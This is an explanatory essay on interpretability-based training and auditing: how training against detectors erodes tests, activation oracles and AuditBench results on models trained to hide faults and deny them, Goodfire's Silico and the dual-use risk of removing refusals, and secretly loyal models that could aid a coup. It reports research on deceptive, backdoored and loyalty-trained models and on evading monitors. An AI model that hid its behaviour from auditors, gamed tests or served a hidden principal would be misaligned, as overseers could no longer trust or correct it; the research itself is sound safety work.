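Some invented numbers show how much a test can lose. Suppose a developer could produce 1,000 candidate models, of which 100 have a dangerous hidden fault. A test passes 90% of the good models and misses 5% of the bad ones, so 810 good models and 5 bad ones pass. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a model is bad, given that it passed, is

P(bad | pass) = (0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.90) = 0.005 / 0.815 ≈ 0.6%

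Now suppose that training has made bad models better at getting past the test, so that it misses 60% of them. The same 810 good models pass, along with 60 bad ones:

P(bad | pass) = (0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.90) = 0.06 / 0.87 ≈ 6.9%

The chance was 10% before anyone ran a test, so a pass is now very weak evidence. The developer may not notice, because the share of candidates that pass has risen from 81.5% to 87%, which looks like an improvement.

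A defender of intentional design could fairly object that steering the training should also produce fewer bad models, since that is its purpose, but the reduction would have to be large. With a miss rate of 60%, the share of bad models would have to fall from 10% to about 0.9% before a pass was as strong evidence of a good model as it was originally. The developer would also need another way to confirm that the share had fallen, because the test could no longer show it.

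### Cheap tools for training, expensive tools for testing

McGrath accepts that using interpretability tools for both training and testing creates a tension. In the Goodfire essay, he suggests using different techniques for each, chosen by how much computation they need. A tool used during training has to process every example, so it must use little computation. A thorough test needs to run only once, before release, so it can use far more.

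He suggests using sparse autoencoders, transcoders and parameter decomposition for training. A transcoder is like a sparse autoencoder, but it imitates what part of the network computes instead of reconstructing the activations at one point. Parameter decomposition splits up the weights themselves.

McGrath would reserve activation oracles and interpretability agents for testing. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions in plain English about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained theirs on a mix of tasks, such as working out from the activations what instructions a model had received. An auditor can record a model's activations while it answers a user, then ask the oracle whether the model is withholding anything. An interpretability agent is an AI system that runs a whole investigation, choosing tools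 and following up its own guesses. McGrath says most of his optimism about the split comes from how strong he expects these agents to become.

### Tools that fail together

Keeping the tools separate helps only if the testing tools can catch what the training tools miss. Suppose two detectors each miss 5% of bad models. If their misses are independent, 0.25% of bad models get past both. If they miss the same models, the second detector adds nothing and 5% still get through.

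McGrath himself writes that if all interpretability tools must rely on some principle about how models represent concepts, there is a limit to how different the tools can be. The most successful ones so far share such an assumption. Networks seem to hold many more concepts than they have neurons by storing them in overlapping patterns, which researchers call superposition, and sparse autoencoders try to separate those patterns.

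If critics of intentional design are right that unwanted lessons will move to where a sparse autoencoder cannot label them, another sparse autoencoder would probably miss them too. A transcoder might also miss them, because it too describes the network in terms of sparse features. McGrath is more hopeful about activation oracles because they can learn to recognise much more complicated patterns.

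He gives no experiment to support this, and there are two reasons to doubt it. Oracles still read activations, often from a single layer, so a change that hides information from a probe at that layer could hide it from an oracle too. An oracle is also flexible enough to learn things its makers never intended, including what to leave out of its answers.

In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, to use a secret word internally without revealing it. In the version of the experiment where the effect was clearest, an oracle trained on the original model's activations named the word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a copy with a different secret word named it 71% of the time, and an oracle trained on a copy with the same secret word named it only 35% of the time.

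The word had not disappeared. Bersia and Gaintseva could still recover it from the oracle's own activations, so the oracle had the information and failed to report it. One plausible reason is that a word present throughout the oracle's training didn't help it answer any particular question, so it learned to ignore the word. (When the copies had learned to refuse outright to discuss the word, all the oracles did worse and the differences between them shrank.)

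A developer might therefore do better to build its test oracle from a version of the model that predates the suspect training. But a detector built for an older version can stop working when the model changes. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) studies this problem in two models and reports that researchers can partly predict which monitors will lose accuracy after an update, which would help them decide what to recheck first. Someone still has to retest the detector on the new model, using examples with known correct answers.

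### A test that has yet to prove itself

Amodei's proposal also assumes that there is a good test to protect, and Nanda doubts that there is. He points out that Anthropic has only very recently begun to mention interpretability in its system cards, the documents it publishes about new models. He regards those uses as experimental and thinks no decision depends on them.

Recent work on particular tools supports his caution. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found that deception probes trained only on neutrally worded examples could fail after trivial style changes. Adding only four styles to the training examples helped the probes work on new styles. But some probes responded to whether a model had been given deceptive instructions and could not detect whether it had actually deceived anyone.

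Activation oracles have their own problems. Nanda co-wrote a March 2026 post titled *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (cited in *Retrieval is Enough*, 2026). *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) examines the difficulty of knowing how much to trust an oracle's answer. An oracle can give a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, and an auditor looking for an unknown fault has no correct answer to compare it with.

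The most extensive comparison of such tools is *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which tested them on 56 models with known faults. Each model was a version of Llama 3.3 70B that had been given one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations about AI safety, and trained not to admit it. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could name up to ten suspected behaviours.

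The agent found the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of its investigations when it had only an ordinary chat interface. The best tool raised this to 58% without reading activations. It used a second model to write many varied openings, which the model under investigation then continued as plain text.

Even the best tool therefore missed the planted behaviour 42% of the time. In the invented example above, a 42% miss rate would leave a 4.9% chance that a model that passed was bad. The comparison is rough, because naming a particular behaviour is harder than deciding that something is wrong. Still, the example's 5% miss rate may be too low even for a test that nobody has trained against.

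The success of a tool that reads only text also suggests that a detector kept out of training doesn't have to use interpretability. A developer who trains on a model's internals could use behavioural tests or the chain of thought only for checking. But a model could still get past a behavioural test if it recognises that it is being tested.

### Do the testing tools survive?

Nobody appears to have published the most important test of McGrath's split, which is to train a model against tools that take little compute and then check whether an activation oracle still works on it. Nanda says he does not know whether it would.

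The closest evidence about probes is discouraging. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (Zhou and Tao, 2026) cites earlier findings that models that learn to evade the probes used in training can also evade other probes, and it argues that a low reading from a training monitor cannot replace a separate check of behaviour. But an oracle might work where a second probe fails, because probes resemble one another much more than they resemble oracles.

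For oracles, the closest evidence comes from AuditBench. Sheshadri and colleagues taught some models their hidden behaviour from documents describing it and others from example conversations. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method. Among the models that had learned from documents and received the milder training, tools that read or alter the models' internals raised the investigating agent's average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. One of these models was hostile to AI regulation. The agent detected this in 1 of 16 investigations by chatting, in 8 with a sparse autoencoder made by Goodfire, and in 14 with an activation oracle.

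This advantage disappeared after the stronger training. With tools for examining a model's internals, the agent did an average of 3.5 points worse than with chat alone on models taught from documents, and 3.8 points worse on models taught from conversations. These averages cover five tools, including the activation oracle, and don't show how much each contributed.

The training targeted what the models said and used no interpretability tool, so it would be wrong to conclude that it broke the oracles. The agent may also have used the tools badly. Sheshadri and colleagues found that noisy tools can distract an agent from more useful lines of inquiry, and that an agent can see relevant evidence without drawing the right conclusion. For example, one model cheated on programming tests. A sparse autoencoder picked out features about the format of programming problems in that model, but the agent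 still failed to identify the cheating. This raises a difficulty for McGrath's plan, which relies on agents to interpret such evidence, although more capable agents may well do better than the small model used here.

### Keeping the detector out of training

Real separation depends first on who holds the detector. If the training team can run it whenever it likes, only the team's restraint keeps the tools separate. Another team or an outside evaluator could hold it instead and return only a verdict. Keeping the method secret is unrealistic, since Karvonen and colleagues have released their code and trained oracles, and anyone can build something similar to train against. But the holder can keep private its own detector, the questions it asks, and the examples it uses to set the threshold.

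Goodfire intends to develop interpretability agents as well as training tools, so someone would have to decide which versions stay out of training. The detector should also have its own source of labels, because if the same language model labels the features used in training and judges the final test, its mistakes could affect both.

The holder also needs a rule for what happens when a model fails. Matt MacDermott argues in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* that this rule can determine whether the test is useful. He imagines a list of training ideas, only 10% of which produce an aligned model (one whose aims match what its developer intended). A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones, but any misaligned model that fails needs only a small change to pass.

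If the developer penalises the model for failing the test during training, MacDermott expects training to find that small change. The final model is then aligned about 10% of the time, the same as with no test. If the developer instead tests only at the end, discards any model that fails and starts again with another idea, a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned.

He compares this to trying to give a million pounds to a French speaker. A donor who asks strangers in the street to translate a phrase will probably find one, but if the donor first announces the phrase on a poster, the person who comes forward will have looked it up.

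Between these extremes, a developer could patch a model that fails and test it again, which would be tempting when the model took months to train. In the invented example with the good test, suppose the developer allows up to twenty tests per model. The patches don't fix the problem, but each gives a bad model another independent 5% chance of passing. The chance that it passes at least once is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Nearly all the good models pass eventually too, so about 64 / (64 + 900), or 6.7%, of the models that pass are bad.

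That is almost as bad as the case where training had raised the miss rate to 60%, even though nobody trained on the detector. Real patches would fix some faults, and repeated tests of similar models would not be independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower. But the calculation shows why Amodei's advice against consulting the test too often needs a numerical limit, which he does not give. A holder could set that limit before the run and count every test of a patched model against it.

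Discarding a model that fails the check and starting again also has limits. MacDermott grants that if only 1% of models are aligned and aligned models are just twice as likely to pass, a model that passes has only about a 2% chance of being aligned. A commenter added that training ideas may succeed or fail together, so if alignment is too hard for any of them to work, discarding models will never produce an aligned one. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy?*, a reply to MacDermott, argues that developers already train on many imperfect signs of alignment and should decide case by case which to use and which to hold back.

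Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* suggests that repeated tests, and even training against a detector, could help research on how to prevent or remove misalignment. The more robust the detector, the more useful this would be. This doesn't have to conflict with a strict release test, because researchers could experiment on a copy of the failed model that nobody will release, then apply what they learn to a new model and check it with a detector not used in the research.

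Some researchers would train a model against every detector they have, if the detectors were varied enough that behaving well was easier than fooling them all. Critics reply that only a detector left out of training could show whether this had worked.

### Measuring correlated failure

A commenter in this debate proposed a test of how much detectors fail together. Researchers would take the AuditBench models, whose faults they already know, and train them against one detection method. They would then measure how much less often the planted behaviour occurs, and how much worse the other methods become at detecting it when it still occurs. To test McGrath's split, they could steer the training with a sparse autoencoder and check whether an activation oracle still finds the behaviour.

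The experiment would need a comparison group that receives the same amount of training without the chosen detector, because any further training can make the other detectors less accurate. Suppose that after training against a sparse autoencoder, the oracle's miss rate on the remaining bad behaviour rises from 5% to 30%, while in the comparison group it rises from 5% to 10%. About 20 points of the increase would then come from training against the autoencoder. (These figures are invented too.)

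Researchers would also have to repeat the experiment with behaviours planted in different ways. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) argues that the training method used to create such models strongly affects how easily interpretability tools can read them, and the AuditBench results vary widely for the same reason. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that faults planted by narrow training may be easier to find than faults that develop more diffusely. If an oracle failed even on these models, that would be strong evidence against relying on the split. If it succeeded, developers would still need to know whether it could find a fault that nobody had planted.

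## What could customers do with a training-steering tool, and what stops misuse?

So far, the people steering training have been developers who wanted a more accurate or better-behaved model. Goodfire also sells its methods to outside customers, some of whom may want a model to do things its original maker trained it to refuse.

### What Silico does

Goodfire's Silico is a workspace where customers can inspect a model's internals and change what training teaches it. According to *Build AI models the way you write software*, Goodfire's product page as of May 2026, an AI agent plans experiments, runs them and returns the results. A customer might use Silico to find out which features led to a wrong prediction, whether part of a model is undertrained, or how to change the training data to remove a fault. Goodfire offers Silico for every type of AI model, not just language models.

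Customers first had to apply through Goodfire's *Request early access to Silico*, a June 2026 form where they gave their company and what they wanted to achieve. By August Goodfire had launched Silico more widely, and The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* put the enterprise price at $1,000 a month per seat. Goodfire's researchers also do such work under contract, at prices that can reach seven figures. A one-year seat costs $12,000, about one eightieth of a million-dollar contract, though it buys software rather than a team of specialists. Verdantix, a research firm, lists a macOS download for individual researchers and an enterprise version that a team can run on its own infrastructure.

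Nathan Labenz, host of The Cognitive Revolution podcast, described several early projects when he interviewed Balsam for the launch. One user had a reinforcement learning run in which the model began every answer with the same token. The user found the cause inside the model and edited the weights instead of restarting the run. The company Prime Intellect was automating post-training. Balsam said that Silico can handle most machine-learning research, that a colleague had used it to make progress on physics problems, and that people often use such tools in ways that surprise him. This wide range of uses is good for sales but makes misuse harder to foresee.

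### The same control, turned the other way

A training-steering tool is dual-use, meaning the same capability can help or harm. For example, developers train models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with a cyberattack. Goodfire has used reward shaping to make such refusals more common, and a customer could use the same method to make them rarer.

Customers can have good reasons to want a model that refuses less. A model may refuse to answer a nurse's question about overdoses or to help a security team test its own network. Training a model to refuse less looks much the same whether the customer is a hospital or a criminal, so anyone trying to prevent misuse has to work out how the customer intends to use the model.

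People who learn what causes a fault in a model also learn how to produce it. Once Goodfire had traced harmful compliance to particular examples in the Dolci dataset, a developer could remove those examples, but someone who wanted a model to comply with harmful requests would also know which ones to keep.

Biology raises the same difficulty. Suppose a company wants a classifier that detects when a model is helping someone with a dangerous pathogen. To build it, researchers learn how the model represents the relevant knowledge, and they can then block answers that draw on that knowledge. The classifier only reads the model's representations and doesn't change them. But someone else could use what the researchers learned to judge whether further training was making the model more capable in that area, which could help them build a more dangerous model.

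Safety testers can use steering to find and report weaknesses in a model, but an attacker could use the same method to find weaknesses to exploit. When Goodfire launched Ember, an earlier product, it described work with the testing company Haize Labs that used feature steering to look for vulnerabilities in models.

### What the tool adds

All of this would matter less if customers could easily do the same things without Silico. The marginal risk of a tool is the harm it adds beyond what people could already do:

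marginal risk = expected harm with the tool − expected harm without it

A training-steering tool could raise the first figure by letting less skilled people succeed, by making each attempt cheaper, or by producing a more capable harmful model. No published study appears to have measured these effects for Silico or a similar product. One can only compare what ordinary fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own data) already allows with the little that Goodfire has reported about steering.

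For a small open-weight model, the tool probably adds very little. Anyone can download the weights and train them further, and commercial services such as Tinker, from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, have made this easy. According to InfoQ (2025), a Tinker developer can switch models by changing a single string of Python code, and the company gives away code for common training methods. Steering might remove refusals with less damage to the model's other abilities, but a small general-purpose model has fewer dangerous abilities to preserve. Balsam told The Cognitive Revolution that he doesn't mind if a customer removes the refusal direction from a small Qwen model, because it won't harm anyone.

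A very large model that can carry out long tasks on its own could do real damage if it stopped refusing harmful requests. But customers could already fine-tune models of this size before Silico reached that scale. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Thinking Machines Lab added Kimi K2 to its fine-tuning service, Tinker, when the service became generally available in December 2025. Kimi K2 is an open-weight model with a trillion weights that is particularly good at using outside software. Customers could also test the model with prompts during training to check whether it was working.

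Labenz recounted an argument he had heard in China that recent open models are too large for an individual to run at home, so a government can control most of the danger by regulating the services that host them. Balsam's remarks suggest that this may not stop organised groups, which could pay to run the models themselves. He said that fine-tuning a recent open model for malicious use isn't very hard, and that such groups would gladly pay a lot for the result.

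It is hard to judge what steering adds to this. Balsam says that Goodfire has made reward shaping work on models with up to a trillion weights, but he gave no measurements. On its web page *Understand and debug your AI model*, Goodfire advertises a cost per intervention about 90 times lower than with a language model as judge. That ratio comes from the hallucination experiment, where the alternative was to have Gemini check facts. It doesn't show that probes make misuse 90 times cheaper, because someone who wants to remove refusals doesn't need a fact-checker.

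Steering isn't very precise yet, either, and often changes more than the trait it targets, though this may improve. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* describes work by Nick Cammarata of Goodfire on GPT-2 XL, an early language model. In 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of its neurons. Using modern AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of 500 randomly sampled neurons have one main meaning. Nanda doubts that this gives a complete picture, since neurons may do something quite different in combination, and nobody yet knows whether the approach will scale to frontier models. But an attacker could manage with much less than a complete picture, because removing a refusal only requires finding the parts that produce it, while a safety check has to account for whatever might go wrong.

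Silico's agent may well add more risk than the interpretability tools do. Fine-tuning a very large model still takes someone who can prepare data, notice when a run has failed and work out why, and the agent is meant to do much of that work. Balsam acknowledges that Goodfire takes on risks that some other agent makers don't, because its agents have access to GPU clusters.

Refusals matter less for a biology model, since a model that generates proteins or DNA may never have had any. The concern is that steering could make the model better at something dangerous. Balsam says Goodfire has used protein models' internal representations to steer them toward producing proteins that bind to a target better than the unsteered model's proteins. Goodfire also reports that a model for designing materials produced about 30% more viable candidates when it received feedback from its own internals. In both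 cases, steering did more than release an ability that training had suppressed.

Even so, these results don't show how much risk steering adds. Balsam compared the steered protein model with the same model unsteered, but the relevant comparison is with what a competent biologist could get from ordinary fine-tuning or from generating many more candidates and keeping the best. Someone would also have to make the design in a laboratory and get it to work. Steering can only draw on what a model has learned, so leaving hazardous sequences out of the training data should limit steering more than it limits further training on new data.

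Balsam is still "pretty worried" about biological risk. Labenz had mentioned a report that researchers had used a generative model to create new viruses that infect only bacteria. Balsam replied that the danger could become real in strange and surprising ways, as had happened in recent incidents involving AI and computer security. He has signed a letter calling for international cooperation to slow AI progress.

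He also insists that restrictions have drawbacks. Anthropic and OpenAI give selected defenders access to their strongest security models, but many start-ups are not in these programmes, so an open model may be the best protection they can get. He calls the most capable models weapons, but thinks that releasing open models still does more good than harm. A defender may even need a model with fewer refusals, to test whether an attack would succeed. This is a reasonable argument for letting known organisations do such work, but a weaker one for letting unknown customers do it, because they may not be defenders.

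### From a filtered menu to a watched agent

Goodfire's safeguards have changed along with its products. It launched Ember in December 2024 to give users direct, programmable access to a model's features. In a post that day, Goodfire listed three safeguards. It removed features associated with dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour, so ordinary users could not steer with them. It filtered the model's inputs and outputs. And it invited safety researchers who wanted to study the removed features to request access, which it would grant case by case.

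The first of these suits a product with a fixed menu of features, since the company can decide what to leave off. But any such filter depends on the omitted features being hard to get elsewhere. Eighteen days later, Goodfire announced free sparse autoencoders for two Llama models, according to its blog index. Anyone could download them and search for features on their own computer, so the filter's value for those models depended partly on whether the free versions left out the same features.

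This approach no longer works well with Silico, because customers can bring their own models and the agent is designed to find features that nobody has labelled. Goodfire therefore has to monitor what customers do.

Balsam said Goodfire has its own layer of guardrails and doesn't rely only on those of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models power the agent. These guardrails include monitors that read activations and a language model that acts as a judge. He didn't want to explain how they all work, because that would make them easier to get around. Goodfire worries most about computer security, and he sees no reason for anyone to run a long automated project on it without talking to the company first.

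A judge may struggle to tell harmful projects from legitimate ones because they can look alike. Suppose that 10 out of 10,000 projects are malicious, and that the judge flags nine of them but also 2% of the others. Goodfire's staff would then have to pick out nine malicious projects from about 209 flagged ones. (The numbers are invented, but real misuse is presumably rare too.) Balsam also thinks the hard part is stopping illegitimate work without stopping legitimate work. He considers the problem of making guardrails that take substantial resources to get around largely solved.

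It is unclear which model the activation monitors read. Companies that rent models from OpenAI or Anthropic don't normally see the activations, so the monitors probably can't read the agent's own. If they read the customer's model, they can lose accuracy as the customer changes it. Goodfire could avoid both problems by running the agent's conversations through a separate open-weight model and monitoring that model's activations, but Balsam didn't say whether the company does this.

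His main rule is that Goodfire lets customers do things to small models that it wouldn't let them do to large ones. For example, customers can remove refusals from a small Qwen model, but they can't remove every guardrail from a highly capable agent with trillions of weights. This fits the marginal-risk argument for general-purpose language models, and it doesn't restrict most research on small models.

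The rule has gaps. Balsam gave no threshold, and many models fall between his two examples, including some that are good at writing code. Small models also keep getting more capable, so a limit based on the number of weights would need regular revision. A biology model could be far smaller than a frontier language model and still be dangerous. A customer could also develop a method on a small model in Silico, then apply it to a large one somewhere else, where Goodfire wouldn't see it.

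The enterprise version may be harder to monitor if it runs on infrastructure the customer controls. Goodfire has passed an independent audit with no exceptions, according to its *Announcing our SOC 2 Type II Compliance*, but the announcement is about security for its partners and doesn't mention misuse by customers.

### What customers agree to

Silico customers sign an order form and accept Goodfire's *Silico Terms of Use*, described here as of June 2026. If the two documents conflict, the order form takes precedence. Goodfire could therefore set stricter or looser limits for individual customers without outsiders knowing.

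Goodfire's public terms contain five restrictions on use. Four protect the company's property by barring customers from copying or modifying the platform, renting or reselling it, reverse-engineering it, or removing its proprietary notices. Only the fifth protects other people. It bars customers from using the platform to break the law or violate anyone's intellectual property or other rights, so it does not cover harm that is lawful and infringes no rights.

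There is no list of behaviours that customers must not train into a model, nor any reference to a separate acceptable-use policy. The restrictions don't mention weapons, cyberattacks, deceiving users or removing refusals. They also don't mention hidden loyalties, which are trained dispositions to serve someone in secret. A customer who strips the refusals from an open-weight model may well break no law by doing so, and then the terms wouldn't forbid it unless the model's own licence did. (The laws that apply to people who modify models vary from place to place.)

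The five restrictions in the terms also don't stop Silico customers from doing two things that Balsam himself thinks unwise. Speaking to The Cognitive Revolution in August, he repeated his warning against using these techniques to make a model less deceptive. He also said developers might agree not to reward a group of cooperating agents together, because the agents may learn to coordinate in ways that people can't perceive.

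Other companies' rules fill part of this gap. Goodfire's terms require customers to follow the terms of any third-party product they use with Silico, and the agent runs on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, counted 46 forbidden uses in OpenAI's policy and 69 in Anthropic's. If the order form passes these rules on, a customer who asks the agent for help with a weapon may be breaking them. But the rules govern the use of Claude or GPT, and it is much less clear that they cover what the customer's own model does afterwards.

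Goodfire can act against more uses than the restrictions cover. It may suspend a customer whose use poses a "security, legal, or operational risk" to Goodfire, the platform or any third party, which could include a dangerous project that breaks no law. A model trained to attack computer networks is plainly a security risk to others, but the clause less clearly covers a model that steers its users towards one company's products. The clause doesn't require Goodfire to suspend anyone, and it describes suspension as temporary. Goodfire can end the contract at once, by written notice, if the customer breaks one of the five restrictions. For other serious breaches, it must allow 30 days if the breach can be fixed.

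The customer bears most of the responsibility. It answers for everything its users do with the platform and must cover Goodfire's losses if outsiders sue over the customer's negligence or misconduct. Goodfire provides the platform "as is" and limits its liability under the agreement to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, which would be $12,000 for one seat at full price. The terms don't require the customer to test the finished model, report incidents, or tell users that anyone has steered it.

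The confidentiality clause creates a less obvious problem, because it could stop Goodfire from warning others about a dangerous project. Suppose Goodfire's monitors flag what looks like an attempt to build a dangerous model, and Goodfire suspends the account. The customer could go to another service, and Goodfire might want to warn that service or a public body. But the project would probably count as the customer's confidential information, which Goodfire may disclose to outsiders only to comply with an order or the law, or to establish rights under the contract. If a court or government body orders disclosure, Goodfire must first notify the customer in writing. The clause contains no exception for preventing serious harm. Such terms are ordinary in commercial contracts and protect customers' trade secrets.

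Goodfire's other contracts differ, but the differences seem to reflect ordinary drafting more than a policy on misuse. The *Master Services Agreement*, for hosted software and services, gives Goodfire an explicit right to monitor use and lets it suspend customers for fraudulent or illegal activity. However, its security clause covers risks to the services and to Goodfire's customers and vendors, not to third parties in general. The *Pilot Agreement*, for companies trying the technology, has the same ban on unlawful use but no suspension clause. If a pilot customer misuses the software, Goodfire must give it 30 days to fix the problem before ending the agreement on that ground.

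### How other services handle it

Thinking Machines Lab has more explicit rules for Tinker. Its *Service Terms of Use* (2026) come with an acceptable-use policy, and the company may suspend anyone who violates it. The company also reserves the right to review what customers do, manually or automatically, but says it has no obligation to. Silico can connect to Tinker, so some Silico customers may have to follow Tinker's policy as well as Goodfire's terms.

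Some services ban specific kinds of misuse. San Francisco Compute Company, which rents out graphics processors, bans malware and attacks on other systems in its *Terms of Service* (2026). In biology, Biohub's *Acceptable Use Policy* forbids violations of biosecurity standards, work on weapons, and attempts to get around safety controls, and gives an address for reporting suspected misuse. Goodfire, which sells to life-science researchers, could easily adopt similar wording.

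A longer list would not stop misuse by itself. Klyman found 127 different restrictions across the policies of 30 developers, only seven of which mentioned weapons, and concluded that such policies are hard to enforce. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) describes an earlier survey in which only three of ten leading developers disclosed how they enforced their policies. Strict enforcement can also keep out researchers with good reasons to study harmful behaviour. A list would still give Goodfire's judge something definite to check projects against. It would also let the company end a contract immediately over a dangerous project, without having to show it was illegal.

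Neither company can take back a model that has left its platform. Thinking Machines Lab lets Tinker customers download certain open models they have modified. Its *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) covers the weights of the models it makes available and any modified versions, so a customer who downloads a model remains bound by the policy, though the company may never find out how the customer uses the model. Goodfire's terms don't extend that far. When a contract ends, the customer must delete Goodfire's software and other property but can keep its own model, including whatever Silico helped train into it.

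## Could control over model values give too much power to a few?

A Silico customer who misuses the tool mainly affects the people who use that customer's model. A handful of frontier developers have far more users, and whoever shapes the values of their models could influence all those users. In Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, hopes that interpretability will let people shape a model at every stage of training so that it "serves humanity and does what we want", but very few people could end up making those choices.

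Control over model values could give too much power to a few people in at least three ways. A developer's leaders could secretly make a widely used model loyal to themselves. A few companies could decide how chatbots used by millions of people talk about politics. Or many developers could come to rely on one company's steering tool, so that an error or a dishonest employee at that company could affect all their models.

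### Loyalty to one person

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a specific actor's interests without its operators, auditors or users knowing. That actor, called the principal, could be a government, a company or a single executive. A model with the narrowest kind of secret loyalty takes one fixed action when it encounters a particular trigger, such as a password. A model with the broadest kind would look for chances to help its principal in every conversation and decide for itself what to do.

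Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) how such a loyalty could help someone seize a country. A coup normally needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running, so it can be stopped if enough of them refuse. If AI systems could do this work, human refusals would matter much less, and much would depend on whether the AI systems refused.

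A leader could have AI systems openly trained to obey, but colleagues and the public could object. A hidden loyalty avoids this objection. Someone with enough authority at a developer trains it into a model, and it survives the remaining training and the safety tests. The model then helps build its successors and passes the loyalty on to them. Governments and armies adopt those systems, believing them to be neutral, and at the decisive moment the systems side with whoever they are secretly loyal to.

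The later steps are no longer entirely hypothetical. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, which Kwon and colleagues wrote to accompany their paper, points out that frontier models already serve millions of military personnel on classified networks and increasingly automate the development of their successors. But steering a model's training doesn't make armies adopt it or make it capable enough to replace soldiers and officials. If better steering helps a plotter, it will help them plant and hide the loyalty.

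A plotter doesn't need a company's steering tools to give a model a narrow loyalty. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, used ordinary fine-tuning to make open-weight models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters favour one particular politician. Under certain conditions, the models encouraged users to take extreme actions on that politician's behalf. They hardly ever did so for similar politicians, and in everyday conversations they behaved almost exactly like the original models. Unlike training on insecure code, this training didn't spill over into general bad behaviour, which would have given the loyalty away.

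A coup would probably need a much broader loyalty, because nobody can write down in advance every situation in which the model should help. Kwon and colleagues say it is still an open question whether current methods can produce a loyal model that judges for itself when and how to act. Goodfire's research could matter most here, because if the company ever manages to train complex values into a model from a written description, the same method could presumably instil devotion to a chief executive. Present methods are a long way from that, as the failed attempts to reduce sycophancy showed.

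Better steering might also reduce the number of people who have to know about a change to a model's values. Training a frontier model takes a large team, and an engineer told to add strange examples to the data could refuse or go to a journalist. An agent like Silico's might let an executive make the change without that engineer. This is inference, since nobody has reported such a case, but it applies to a developer's staff the same reasoning that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar apply to soldiers and officials.

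### Could an auditor find it?

Interpretability might also help to expose a hidden loyalty. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested something close to this in a 2025 auditing game. One side trained a model to have a hidden objective. The other side, who didn't know what it was, tried to discover it with varying levels of access and information. According to Lamerton and Roger, methods that used sparse autoencoders could recover the objective, while asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions. (Kwon and colleagues, summarising the same work, describe the results of direct questioning as mixed.)

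The auditing game supports the case for interpretability, but only where auditors can access the model's activations, which ordinary customers of a closed model can't. It also involved a hidden objective, which isn't the same as loyalty to a person. In the later AuditBench experiments, tools for reading internals lost their advantage when models had received stronger training not to confess.

Lamerton and Roger tested what auditors could do without access to the models' internals. They questioned their secretly loyal models directly, wrote the beginnings of answers for the models to continue, and had an automated agent investigate. Every method failed when the auditor knew only that models can have secret loyalties. Telling the auditor what conditions activated the loyalty didn't help.

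Knowing the principal's name did help a little. Direct questions then exposed the loyalty in the three main models about 10% to 17% of the time. An auditor can improve the odds by asking many questions. If each has an independent 10% chance of success, at least one of 30 will succeed with probability 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. Even one hit would be strong evidence of a loyalty, because the original models produced no confirmed hits when Lamerton and Roger gave them the same tests.

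An auditor could therefore go through a fairly short list of people with the power and motive to corrupt a model: political leaders, senior officials and people with access to the developer's training systems. This is more promising than searching for an unknown fault. But some of Lamerton and Roger's models almost never showed signs of loyalty, even when the auditor had the right name. The automated agent also had trouble with false alarms. When given both the name and the conditions, it got loyal-looking answers from some of the original models too.

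Someone who can read the model's activations could look for a name that affects its decisions more than similar names do. Kwon and colleagues think this gives interpretability a well-defined target, but warn that such an effect may be hard to distinguish from that of ordinary knowledge. Any model has learned far more about a famous president than about an unknown politician, so it will treat the two differently even if it has no loyalty to either. A narrow loyalty that depends on a simple trigger may also leave little trace in the activations.

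Lamerton and Roger had more success examining the training data. A language model that read samples of it could pick out many of the examples that taught the loyalty, even when they were a small share of the total, though it became less precise as that share fell. Kwon and colleagues caution that data that looks harmless can still pass on traits.

Steering could also weaken this check through reward shaping, because a setting in the training code could reward deference to one person even if the text were ordinary. An investigator would then have to examine the code and its settings as well as the data. Both are controlled by the people the investigator might suspect.

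The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, argues that the executive branch has every incentive to catch a model that favours its developer or a foreign power, but none to catch one that favours the executive branch itself. It also says that no independent body checks models for loyalty to the executive branch, and that the government institutions that could do so keep their evaluations classified.

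A clean audit result would also go out of date if the model kept learning. Balsam told The Cognitive Revolution that whether monitoring can ever be enough depends on whether a model's weights stay fixed after release. If they don't, he thinks controlling the model's training is the only option left, and he sees this as a reason to develop steering. But whoever controls the training could also give the model a loyalty after the audit.

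### The values of a chatbot that millions consult

A company can influence politics without a secret plot if enough people ask its chatbot about politics. According to Fortune (2025), voters were increasingly turning to chatbots for election information by the 2024 US presidential race. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is the clearest public example of what happens when a company adjusts such a system.

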